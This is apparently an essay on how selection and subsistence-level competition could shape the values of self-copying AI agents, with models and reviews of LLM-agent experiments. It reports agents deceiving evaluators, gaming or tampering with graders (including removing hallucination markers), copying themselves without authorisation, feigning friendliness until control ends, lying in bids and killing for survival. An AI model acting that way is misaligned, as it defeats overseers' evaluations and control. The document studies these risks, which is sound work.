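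These experiments show that agents with the same weights can come to differ, but not that the changed agents would earn more. An owner can also undo such changes by starting every new agent from one tested version, although this discards what earlier agents learned.

Exact copying also keeps an agent's traits together. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a useful gene can spread without the harmful ones it first appeared with. When an owner copies a whole agent, the copy keeps the original's honesty or ruthlessness as well as its skill. A friendly agent can therefore take over because it is cheap to run, like the thrifty givers in the job-market model. Its advantage lasts until someone makes an equally cheap agent without the friendliness.

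### How long a rare type takes to spread

Suppose one agent in a million is unfriendly, and that its type's growth rate is higher by 0.05, or about 5 per cent, per agent lifetime. The ratio of unfriendly to friendly agents then grows exponentially at that rate. If the starting share is q and the advantage is s, the unfriendly type reaches half the population after about

t = ln(1/q)/s

lifetimes. For one in a million, that is 13.8 divided by 0.05, or 276 lifetimes. During the first 184 of these, unfriendly agents make up less than 1 per cent of the population, so a survey of a few dozen agents would probably miss them. If one agent in a billion is unfriendly, the wait is only half as long again, at 414 lifetimes. If there is no such agent and none arises, it never happens.

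If agents work for 1,000 hours before replacement, 276 lifetimes take about 31 years. The same number of lifetimes would take less than 12 days if owners started each agent for an hour-long task and then deleted it, provided the advantage was still 5 per cent per lifetime.

The formula describes smooth growth, but a single agent can fail through bad luck. In a standard biological model, where the number of offspring varies at random, a lone mutant with a 5 per cent advantage has about a one-in-ten chance of founding a lasting lineage. So a few unfriendly agents would often disappear before selection had much effect.

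### A steady rate of value change

The protection that exact copying gives is fragile, because it depends on unfriendly agents never arising. Suppose the population starts with none, but a small share μ of friendly agents turns unfriendly in each lifetime and passes the change on. The unfriendly share p then changes at the rate

dp/dt = (μ + sp)(1 − p)

Here μ covers new changes in values, and sp covers the spread of existing ones. This table gives results for a very large population.

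| Friendly agents that turn unfriendly per lifetime | Lifetimes until half are unfriendly, if it brings a 5 per cent advantage | Lifetimes until half are unfriendly, if it brings no advantage | Final unfriendly share, if it brings a 5 per cent disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 355 | 693 million | 0.000002 per cent |
| 1 in a million | 216 | 693,000 | 0.002 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77 | 693 | 2 per cent |
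| 1 in 100 | 32 | 69 | 20 per cent |

If one friendly agent in a million turns unfriendly each lifetime, unfriendly agents reach half the population sooner than they did when one agent in a million was unfriendly from the start, because new ones keep arriving. At the same rate of change but with no selective advantage, they would take 693,000 lifetimes to reach half. Selection also depends on these changes, since a population that started out entirely friendly would otherwise have no unfriendly agents to favour.

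Reducing the chance that a copy is changed from one in a million to one in a billion delays the spread of unfriendly agents by only about 140 lifetimes. Reversing the advantage, so that selection favours friendly agents, has a much larger effect, because unfriendly agents then stay in the minority even if changes are fairly frequent. Reliable copying matters more in small populations. Among 1,000 agents, a one-in-a-million change occurs about once every 1,000 lifetimes, and most of the lineages it starts die out.

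People may also have to keep selecting for the traits they want. In Lo and Zhao's model of human and AI populations, friendliness established by restricting which AIs people deploy gradually erodes after the restrictions end, unless something else rewards it.

### Copies that fail together

Exact copies share weaknesses as well as values. A security flaw or a faulty update can stop a whole lineage at once, and people may then decide how much of it to restore. Lo and Zhao show that this can favour agents that help humans, even if helping slows their growth in ordinary times.

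Suppose a selfish lineage and a helpful one each start with 100 agents. The selfish lineage grows by 10 per cent a month and the helpful one by 5 per cent. After nine months, a failure stops every agent in both. If people restore 80 per cent of the helpful agents and 20 per cent of the selfish ones, there will be 124 helpful agents and 47 selfish ones. If people cannot tell the two apart and restore half of each, the selfish lineage ends up larger, with 118 agents against 78.

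The advantage also disappears if a lineage can restore itself. In Lo and Zhao's model, it can weaken even if lineages get no better at restoring themselves, because a growing AI population leaves less of the limited human help for each AI.

### Changes that do not wait for mutation

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems can pass on what they acquire and improve by design, without relying on useful random mutations.

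Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how quickly populations adjust when conditions change. In their simulation, one agent in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to eliminate 99 per cent of the loss in growth caused by the old behaviour. This falls to 22 generations if the other agents close a tenth of their remaining gap to the best behaviour in each generation and pass on the improvement. It falls to 6.2 if they also create one variant of themselves per generation, which closes up to half of the gap before learning begins. With learning, the population adjusts even if no agent has the best behaviour at the start.

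In this model, "best" means best for growth. If unfriendly behaviour raises earnings, agents that learn from their earnings can all move towards it at once, even if none were unfriendly at the start.

The outcome also depends on the test that picks the variants. Lo and Zhao find that when this test is slightly wrong, agents approach the wrong behaviour as quickly as they would approach the right one, and trying more variants speeds this up. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. One of its descendants achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect when it had falsely reported using a tool.

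### AIs that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (April 2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris models AIs that design the next generation while people decide how much computing power each design gets. The model replaces the small random mutations of biology with a branching tree of programs. Each program has fixed chances of proposing various successors, and people do not control those chances. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people allocate to its successors. A lineage never returns to an earlier point on the tree, though a program may propose a copy of itself.

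A program's immediate fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success, because its successors may be better or worse than it is. Harris therefore defines the lineage exponent

g = lim Z(t)^(1/t) as t → ∞

where Z(t) is the size of the program's whole line of descendants after t generations. This is the average factor by which the line multiplies per generation in the long run. If one program has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, its line doubles once and then stops growing, so its exponent is 1. A program whose line always has a fitness of 1.1 has an exponent of 1.1, and its descendants are more numerous from the eighth generation on.

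Selection in this model need not raise fitness. If every AI proposes a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, fitness falls in every generation, and selection can't prevent this because there is never a better design to choose. Biology has a milder version called "survival of the flattest". If one type averages 2 offspring, of which half work, and another averages 1.5, of which 90 per cent work, the second type wins with 1.35 working offspring against 1. An AI that earns a lot but often designs broken successors could likewise lose to one that earns less but whose successors work more often.

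Exact copying can prevent the decline. Harris supposes that every program has at least some minimum chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, he proves that average fitness converges to the highest value that any reachable program can have or approach. Take a limit of 2 and an η of one tenth:

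1. Choose any level just below the limit, such as 1.9. Some reachable program has a higher fitness, say 1.95, and its locked copies multiply by 1.95 in every generation.
2. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9.
3. An unlocked program above 1.9 may multiply by up to 2, but at least a tenth of its successors are locked copies with the same high fitness. The rest multiply by at most 1.8.
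4. The locked copies above 1.9 therefore outgrow everything else and take over. The same argument works for any level closer to 2.

Exact copying keeps selection from starting when all agents are alike, but once a better-paid variant exists, it preserves that variant unchanged.

The upper limit on fitness also matters because without one, a new program can be so successful that it outweighs all the earlier locked copies, even if many of its own successors fail. Low-fitness programs can then remain a large part of the population. Even with a limit, convergence means only that almost all programs end up near the maximum, which isn't enough if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

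### Selection for capability and deception together

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the AIs. He assumes the two vary independently, so a deceptive AI is as good at designing capable successors as an honest one.

| Fitness | Honest with evaluators | Deceives evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Modest capability | 1.0 | 1.2 |
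| High capability | 1.3 | 1.5 |

In this example, evaluators reward capability, and the honest, capable AI beats the deceptive, less capable one. But the AI that is both capable and deceptive outnumbers the honest, capable AI by more than 17 to 1 after 20 generations, starting from equal numbers. Harris proves that with locked copies and an upper limit on fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values.

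The result depends on deception increasing fitness. If evaluators catch deception often enough and respond by cutting off computing power, the part of fitness that depends on deception is highest for an AI that does not deceive, and the same proof then implies that selection favours honesty. The result might also change if the skills conflicted, for example if planning a deception used computing power that an AI needed for its work.

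As a remedy, Harris proposes allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, and keeping fitness bounded. AIs would then gain nothing from impressing people, though he accepts that they might still exploit flaws in the task. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

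Objective criteria have another drawback for friendliness, because a purely computational task removes the extra payment that buyers may offer to agents they recognise as friendly. Unless the task measures how an agent treats people, friendly agents bear the cost of being friendly and earn nothing for it. Objective criteria are therefore better for selecting skills that a program can check than for selecting concern for human interests.

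The AIs in Harris's model do not communicate, form alliances or change how they design successors in response to what other AIs or people do, and they cannot merge their code or borrow from rivals. The model therefore leaves out collusion between copies, and evaluators and AIs that keep adapting to one another. It also assumes that people control the computing power, but Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. This would let a lineage grow without people allocating it any computing power.

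### Competing now to preserve values

An agent that foresees selection could try to escape it by working as hard and spending as little as its most ruthless rival, and acting on its own values only once it was secure. Selection depends on what agents do, so values that do not yet affect behaviour do not put an agent at a disadvantage. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro on why an agent might want to protect its values. If someone altered a book-loving agent to enjoy burning books, its future self would no longer preserve them.

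An agent can postpone acting on some values but not others. One that wants humanity to flourish in a century can earn money now and spend it on people later. One that is committed to never deceiving clients or harassing debtors can't wait, because doing either in the meantime would already violate the commitment. Such commitments cost money in every period of competition, so foresight does not protect them from selection.

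Postponing action on an expensive value also works only if competition eventually eases, perhaps because the agent's lineage wins the market or an authority limits copying. Until then, an agent at subsistence has no surplus to save for acting on the value later. If competition never eases, the agent either keeps postponing or acts on the value and accepts the competitive disadvantage it was trying to avoid.

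An agent that postpones acting on a value has to pass that value on to its successors in the meantime. Suppose half the agents in a market are postponing acting on some value, and the other half do not care what their successors value. Suppose also that checking whether each redesigned successor still holds the value lowers a lineage's growth rate by 1 per cent per lifetime, and that without checks, 2 per cent of the agents that still hold the value lose it each lifetime.

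| Lifetimes until competition ends | Share of all agents that hold the value, with checks | Share of all agents that hold the value, without checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 100 | 27 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 300 | 5 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

Checking is worth the resources it uses here, but it only slows the loss, so postponing works best when the competition will be short. With exact copying, checks use almost no resources, since comparing two files is enough to show that a copy has the same weights. But a lineage that only makes exact copies falls behind when rivals design better successors. Each redesigned successor takes more resources to check, and agents that are content with any powerful successor do not have to spend them.

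Acting ruthlessly for a long time may also change the agent. Shao and colleagues gave leading 2025 models records of which past actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro harmed users or the business they served by repeating actions that had scored well. In one example, a customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for. An agent that learned from years of profitable ruthlessness might stop treating it as temporary, especially if its copies inherited the records but not the original reason for acting that way.

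An agent can also preserve unfriendly values by postponing action on them and hiding them until people no longer control copying. If people select agents by behaviour, such an agent will act friendly for as long as they keep selecting, but selection will not remove its unfriendly values.

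## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Several research groups have put populations of language-model agents into games where food, money or some other resource runs short. Most of these experiments show how agents react to scarcity. To measure selection, an experiment must let some types of agent leave more copies than others, and only a few of them do.

Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind tied the number of agents to their earnings as early as 2018. In the method they introduced, Malthusian reinforcement learning, a group of agents grows when its average reward rises and shrinks when it falls. They found that the changing population sizes led agents to explore new strategies and helped groups divide up work. Their agents were neural networks that learned by trial and error in simple simulated worlds, so the study didn't test honesty or friendliness.

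### Four moral types among hunter-gatherers

The closest test of selection on dispositions uses a simulated society of hunter-gatherers. In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Ziheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) instructed each GPT-5-mini agent to act as one of four moral types. Universal agents help anyone and harm nobody, reciprocal agents help those who help in return, kin-focused agents help only their relatives, and selfish agents help nobody, not even their own children.

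Each agent has health points, which fall a little at every step and faster after an injury. It dies when they run out. It can collect plants safely or hunt animals, which provide more food but fight back, so hunting works better in groups. It can also give health points away, send messages, rob, fight and reproduce. Children always inherit their parent's type, so the experiment measures selection.

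Each run started with eight agents, two of each type. This table gives the number of runs in which each type had at least one living member at step 80.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Fewer chances to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

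When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents accepted help from everyone and spent their surplus on their families, which eventually grew large enough to support themselves. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents shared it fairly within their hunting parties and kept others out. Selfish agents attacked one another, and kin-focused agents attacked selfish ones.

Ziheng and colleagues conclude that selection strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting, but the counts support a weaker conclusion. Selfish agents survived in a quarter of the runs both when food was plentiful and when it was scarce, and with plentiful food they survived as often as reciprocal agents did. Scarcity had the largest effect on kin-focused agents, which survived in six of eight runs when food was plentiful and in none of four when it was scarce. If the food supply made no difference, chance would produce a gap that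 large about 6 per cent of the time, and a change as large as the reciprocal agents' improvement about 22 per cent of the time.

Luck matters a lot when a type has only two founders, because one failed hunt can remove half of it. Even with plentiful food, fewer than two of the four types survived to step 80 on average. Counting surviving types also gives a type with one survivor the same weight as a type with ten.

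Ziheng and colleagues defined selfish agents as parents that don't feed their young. This put the selfish agents at a disadvantage, because newborns have few health points and usually need a parent to feed them. The researchers chose this definition to keep selfish agents distinct from kin-focused ones, and compared the selfish agents to fish that produce many young and then leave them. A ruthless AI agent need not have this disadvantage, because its owner can pay for its copies until they earn their own income.

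In the runs with scarce food, agents could also see each other's moral types, which made selfish agents easy to exclude. When types were hidden, universal agents survived in all four runs, partly because they never wasted time or lost allies by misjudging others. But no setting combined hidden types with scarce food, and agents in a poor market would probably face both at once.

The experiment had no mutation, so a reciprocal family could never produce a member that took help and gave none. Such free-riders were the main threat in the earlier example of a lineage that had taken over by helping its own copies. The experiment therefore tested which of four fixed characters outlasted the others, but not whether a cooperative population would stay cooperative.

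### Selection through bankruptcy

Selection made answers shorter and less accurate in the arithmetic market that charged agents for every token. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a market that charged nothing for tokens but fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Accuracy in that market rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds, and instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" spread. Both markets removed bankrupt agents and copied profitable ones in the same way, so the difference came from what each market charged for.

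In the market that charged for tokens, selection for short answers reduced accuracy even though wrong answers were never rewarded. Agents that wrote more tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82. Selection for low running costs might likewise remove honesty or caution if those require more computation.

Selection can act quickly in a population this small. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, compared with none of the ten control runs. The agents never met or traded with one another, so the experiment could not test cooperation.

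In an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which Pilgrim and colleagues describe, agents played a game in which they could donate resources to each other. After each of ten generations, the half with the most resources survived and gave advice to newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those running on GPT-4o and showed no reliable change among those running on Gemini 1.5. The study had no control in which survival was random, so Vallinder and Hughes could not tell whether selection caused these changes or whether newcomers tended to write more or less generous strategies than their advisers.

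In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market in which agents pay rent and can go bankrupt. The agents bid for the right to take the next step of a shared task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward the step earns. An agent can therefore profit from one kind of help to unrelated agents, which is leaving the work in a state that they will pay to take over. The system periodically copies wealthy agents with small changes to their instructions.

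In this market, a population of small Llama models limited to short answers raised its score on a mathematics test from 15.9 per cent to an average of 43.9 per cent, and to 57 per cent in the best run. Raising the rent, or changing the rewards in either direction, lowered the average by two to five points. This is real selection under running costs, but Qi and colleagues measured how well the population solved problems, not whether its members became more honest or helpful. Selection also did not cause all of the improvement, because a language model rewrote bankrupt agents' instructions to correct their mistakes.

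Traits that don't affect copying can decay even without selection against them. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, one lineage carried 100 facts in its genome but was selected only for copying itself accurately and with few resources. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines that contained facts had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. Another lineage, selected only for skill at a simple game, played perfectly by step 107, but by then copying took twice the resources. A disposition that doesn't affect an agent's income or expenses could disappear in the same way if copying is inexact.

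### Users who copy successful assistants

Owners can also spread a type of agent by imitating each other. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each choose one of three models for their assistant and tell it to put either the group's interests or its own first. The model describes a strategy in words and turns it into a program, which plays 20 rounds of a game in a group of 4 or 64.

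After each set of games, every user looks at one randomly chosen peer and may switch to that peer's model and instruction. A user whose assistant earned the minimum copies a peer whose assistant earned the maximum 73 per cent of the time. If their assistants earned the same amount, the user copies the peer half the time. Selection is therefore fairly weak, but it runs for 2,000 generations.

The assistants played three games. In the first, a public-goods game, each contribution doubled in value. In the second, at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, the players shared a resource that regrows, such as a forest. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0 per cent at the lowest possible total payoff and 100 per cent at the highest.

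| Game | Users who chose the group's interests, groups of 4 | The same, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40 per cent | 11 per cent | 65 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Preventing a disaster | 18 per cent | 9 per cent | 57 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Regrowing resource | 56 per cent | 19 per cent | 91 per cent | 15 per cent |

As in the earlier calculations, a contributor's return falls as the group grows, from 50 cents per dollar in a group of four to about 3 cents in a group of 64. Contributing loses money in both, but the high earnings of an entirely cooperative group attract imitators, and chance will sometimes produce such a group among four assistants but almost never among 64.

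The study measures selection among models and instructions, but no assistant pays running costs or goes out of business. It is therefore evidence about large groups, and it applies to agents at subsistence only where they also have to share resources in large groups. The exact results changed with the strength of selection, but large groups did worse throughout.

A selfish instruction also didn't always produce selfish conduct. With the regrowing resource and groups of four, 41 per cent of users ended up with a Gemini model told to put itself first, yet welfare was still 91 per cent because Gemini's selfish strategies in small groups left enough of the resource to regrow. An owner who copies an instruction therefore does not know what disposition it will produce until the assistant has acted in the new setting.

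### Sharing and killing when food runs out

Other experiments measure only behaviour. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, modelled their simulation on Sugarscape, a computer model of agents that gather food on a grid. Agents spend energy to move and die when they run out. They can share energy, reproduce, or kill other agents and take their energy. Their instructions do not tell them to survive.

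In the harshest test, two agents began next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Even staying still cost 1 unit per step, so killing the other agent could only delay death. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

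These percentages are imprecise because they seem to come from only six trials per model. They are all multiples of one-sixth, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of its six trials. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the models that never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami link aggression to larger models.

They also told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed every time when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. If models differ this much in how readily they sacrifice themselves for a task, selection would have variation to act on.

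But these differences were not under selection within a run. In the larger simulations, where agents could reproduce, all agents in a population ran the same model with the same instructions, so the children of an agent that shared energy would be no more generous than any other agent's children. Counts of attacks and gifts in these runs therefore show how one model reacts to its surroundings, even when many agents die.

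### Trade as living costs rise

Theoretical models give conflicting answers on whether hardship makes agents more cooperative. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied how much food each agent used per turn in games with 16 agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents could gather food, trade, attack, rest and train, and each game lasted up to 60 turns.

| Food each agent needs per turn | Trades | Turns played | Trades per ten turns | Attacks | Survivors |
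|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two games) | 11 and 12 | 60 and 60 | 1.8 and 2.0 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 2.0 | 63 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 4.8 | 61 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 2.8 | 39 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 4.0 | 19 | 1 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation is greatest under medium pressure, which matches a psychological theory that moderate stress improves performance. The total number of trades follows that pattern, but the game with the highest living cost had few trades mainly because it ended after 20 turns. Until then, agents traded about twice as often per turn as they did at the lowest living cost.

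Pasichnyk ran only one game at every cost except the lowest, so the peak of 29 trades could be due to chance. A configuration error also left out a living cost of 3. Agents in these games could not reproduce, and nothing carried over from one game to the next, so the results concern only behaviour.

In another game, survival took few resources and agents could reproduce by finding a partner. The agents made no attacks, and they tried to reproduce 17 times and had three offspring. The offspring inherited attributes such as strength, but three births are far too few to measure selection. The game also used a smaller grid and different rules, so the prospect of having offspring may not be why the agents didn't attack.

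### Crowding a limited resource

Agents can also harm each other unintentionally by all trying to use something at once. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource with room for one to six of them. The agents ran on very small, old language models that could fit on a phone or in a car. An agent scored a point for using the resource when there was room or staying away when there was not, and lost a point otherwise.

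Johnson compared simple populations with more sophisticated ones, in which the agents ran on different models, learned from their scores and formed groups. The sophisticated populations overloaded the resource least when it had room for four or more agents, but the simplest population did best when it had room for three or fewer. When there was room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds.

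The simplest agents, though, had the advantage of starting with the right probability. They did not predict anything, and each tried to get in with a fixed probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. With one place for seven agents, that rule overloads the resource in about 26 per cent of rounds. Agents in a real market would have to be told the right probability or work it out.

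"Intelligence" in the title therefore mostly means variety, learning and grouping. Johnson also cites work by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the small models in the same game. The experiment involved no copying or bankruptcy, and its scores are a poor measure of income. An agent that always stayed away would win most rounds when the resource was overloaded, but an agent at subsistence that never gets work goes bankrupt.

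### Agents that learn to lie in bids

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied honesty in a contest for contracts. Six models bid in 50 invented scenarios, each with a private description of what the bidder could really do. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only the bids, and later counted the lies. Even when the instructions did not mention deception, at least 84 per cent of each model's single-round bids contained a lie.

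The agents then reviewed a contest and rewrote their own instructions. When deception was allowed, a Qwen model's share of contracts rose from 12 to 56 per cent, and it also lied more. The experiment shows individual agents adjusting to a client who cannot check their claims or punish them later. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rivals cannot displace once it is common, but the experiment does not establish this because each agent revised its instructions only once and left no copies.

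### Agents that pay their own bills

A few projects have moved beyond simulation. Spore.fun, which began in late 2024, let AI agents issue cryptocurrency tokens, pay for their computing with the proceeds and produce offspring if they earned enough. Agents that failed were supposed to shut down. The design included inheritance and running costs, but the agents' income depended on speculators buying their tokens. Such a market would favour agents that attract attention, whether or not they do useful work.

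In February 2026 Sigil Wen released Automaton, software for agents that are meant to earn money, pay for their own servers and replicate. According to the software's description, an agent that "cannot pay" will "stop existing". TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, reports that thousands of these agents were running that month and that some used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes.

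An agent given credit can spend it quickly and survive without any income until it runs out. A count of running agents also doesn't show which ones produced copies or how those copies differed. COAI's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* criticises the project for having no behavioural benchmarks or outside evaluation, and for relying on agents to audit themselves. Without such measurements, even a large population of self-funding agents would provide little evidence about which dispositions spread.

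### The influence of human writing

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about starvation, betrayal and rescue. Masumori and Ikegami think their agents learned survival behaviour from this writing. Pasichnyk similarly compares a model's training data to genetic memory. On this view, an agent that kills for food may be continuing a kind of story it learned in training, especially since, according to its instructions, it would die without energy and could "attack and kill" others.

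When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent. With six trials per condition, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials with or without the sentence. A model whose behaviour changes as much as GPT-4o's did with one added sentence might also behave differently when real money is at stake.

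Although human writing influences the results, they are still relevant because agents in real markets learn from the same material. Human writing has the most influence on what a population starts with and which new variants appear. In the arithmetic market, for example, a language model wrote every new set of instructions, but which ones spread depended on what the market paid for.

In the hunter-gatherer society, human writing probably influenced survival too. Agents decided whom to trust, feed or attack, and the types they could see had names such as "selfish". If they shunned selfish agents because people treat selfish characters that way in stories, those agents' low survival rate partly reflects the stories. Researchers could check this by replacing the names with meaningless codes and letting agents judge each other only by their actions. The result might still carry over to markets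 where clients and competitors are also language models with the same ideas about whom to shun.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures which dispositions spread in a population of agents that grows until its members barely cover their running costs and then stays at that level for many lifetimes. Measuring this would require a market in which agents earn money from clients, pay for computing and use any surplus to make copies of themselves. A comparison market would limit the number of agents so that earnings stay well above costs.

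Agents would differ in their inherited tendencies to help other agents, to report faults in their own work and to refuse profitable jobs that harm outsiders. These tendencies should vary independently, because otherwise honest agents might succeed only because they are also generous. Clients would need some chance of discovering lies, and the simulation would need to include outsiders so that researchers could measure the harm done to them.

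The population would also have to be much larger than in most existing experiments. If half the agents have a disposition that lowers their growth rate by 0.05 per lifetime, or about 5 per cent, selection reduces their share from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent after ten lifetimes. If chance also affects which agents leave descendants, it can easily hide this decline in a small population.

| Agents in the population | Fall in share due to selection | Typical change due to luck |
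|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 points | 32 points |
| 1,000 | 12 points | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 12 points | 1.6 points |

In *Jevolution*, Huang, Hooda and Gupta (2026) describe a simulated world in which rabbits inherit traits such as sociability with small random changes, and new rabbits also arrive from outside. The average trait can change through mutation, luck or immigration, even without selection. To attribute a change to selection, they say, researchers would need to track the reproductive success of each lineage and compare the results with populations in which traits are fixed or not inherited. Markets that remove and copy agents at random, as in the study by Pilgrim and colleagues, would be a similar control.

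At the end of the experiment, researchers should test the original agents and their descendants in both a rich and a poor market, much as Mueller and colleagues tested flies at different densities. If descendants from the poor market still lie more than the original agents when both are tested in the rich market, their lying is not just a response to poverty, and selection has probably changed the population.

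Pasichnyk's 22 games cost between 50 and 100 dollars in total. If each agent cost 1 dollar an hour to run, a population of 1,000 agents with one-hour lifetimes would cost 10,000 dollars over ten lifetimes. Ten runs each of a rich market, a poor market and a random control for each market would cost 400,000 dollars. But an hour is hardly long enough to win or lose a client's trust. With lifetimes of 100 hours, the same experiment would cost 40 million dollars, so researchers would probably have to use smaller models or a simulation in which reputations form faster.

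## What could keep agents above subsistence

An agent's income might stay above its running costs if the amount of work for agents grows faster than the number of agents, if an authority limits copying, or if someone gives agents extra money. Each of these could also change which traits spread.

### Growth against copying

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. At that rate, the capacity to run agents doubles about every five and a half months. By comparison, agents in the example trade with a 500-dollar set-up cost double in just under six days when the market is almost empty.

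If demand grew as fast as capacity, agents' incomes would rise only slightly. Suppose the number of agents that clients will hire at any given price grows 4.6-fold a year, and agents spend all their income beyond running costs on copying themselves. Their numbers keep pace with demand once an hour's work sells for $1.59, which is 9 cents more than the price that covers running costs and replacement. Faster growth in demand would support a higher price.

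| Time for demand to double | Price at which the number of agents keeps pace |
|---|---|
| No growth | 1.50 dollars |
| 5.5 months | 1.59 dollars |
| 29 days | 2.00 dollars |
| 10 days | 3.00 dollars |

Outside investors would bring these prices closer to 1.50 dollars, because agents would no longer have to save up for each copy. Some demand grows very fast, but a large market could hardly sustain such growth for long. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A year at that rate would multiply demand by 4,096.

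Hardware also limits how fast agents can multiply, but a shortage of it would not make them richer. Suppose the trade has hardware for only 1,000 agents, so that an hour's work sells for 3 dollars. Agent owners who want to run more agents will bid for the machines until running an agent costs 2.50 dollars an hour. That leaves 50 cents an hour, just enough to pay for the agent's replacement. The agents are then back at subsistence, and the extra income from the shortage goes to the hardware's owners.

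Running costs are falling too. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

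If the running cost in the example trade suddenly fell 13-fold, from 1 dollar an hour to 8 cents, every agent would at first have 1.42 dollars left over instead of 50 cents. Copying would then resume. Within about three weeks, the number of agents would rise from 2,500 to nearly 3,400, and the price would approach 58 cents, which again covers only running costs and replacement. Cheaper computing therefore lowers the subsistence level, but agents soon return to it. Clients may also come to expect better work, and if an agent has to run the newest model to find work, its running cost will fall less than 13-fold.

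Human incomes have stayed above subsistence for two centuries because economies grew faster than populations. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) attributes this to slow human reproduction and to people wanting fewer children than they could support. Software has neither limit unless someone builds it in. Bostrom adds that even if a civilisation expanded at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially, while unrestricted copying would increase its population exponentially.

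### Bostrom's case for coordinated control

Bostrom worries about what competition would eliminate once minds can be software. In one scenario, uploaded minds buy specialised modules for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for running their own lives. More efficient rivals displace uploads that still do these things for themselves. The result could be a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious, but humour, play and love have disappeared because endless drudgery earns more.

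These are possibilities that Bostrom does not predict. A trait that uses up resources can survive if it helps its owner in some other way, as a peacock's tail does by showing that the peacock is fit. Bostrom doubts that play or art would survive among uploads as signals of this kind, because an auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly with fewer resources. Under the selection argument, honesty and friendliness to humans are at risk only where they cost an agent more than they earn it.

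He counts it as a loss even if the agents with valued traits never die out. They might keep their numbers and property while rivals claim everything else, leaving them with an ever smaller share of the world's resources.

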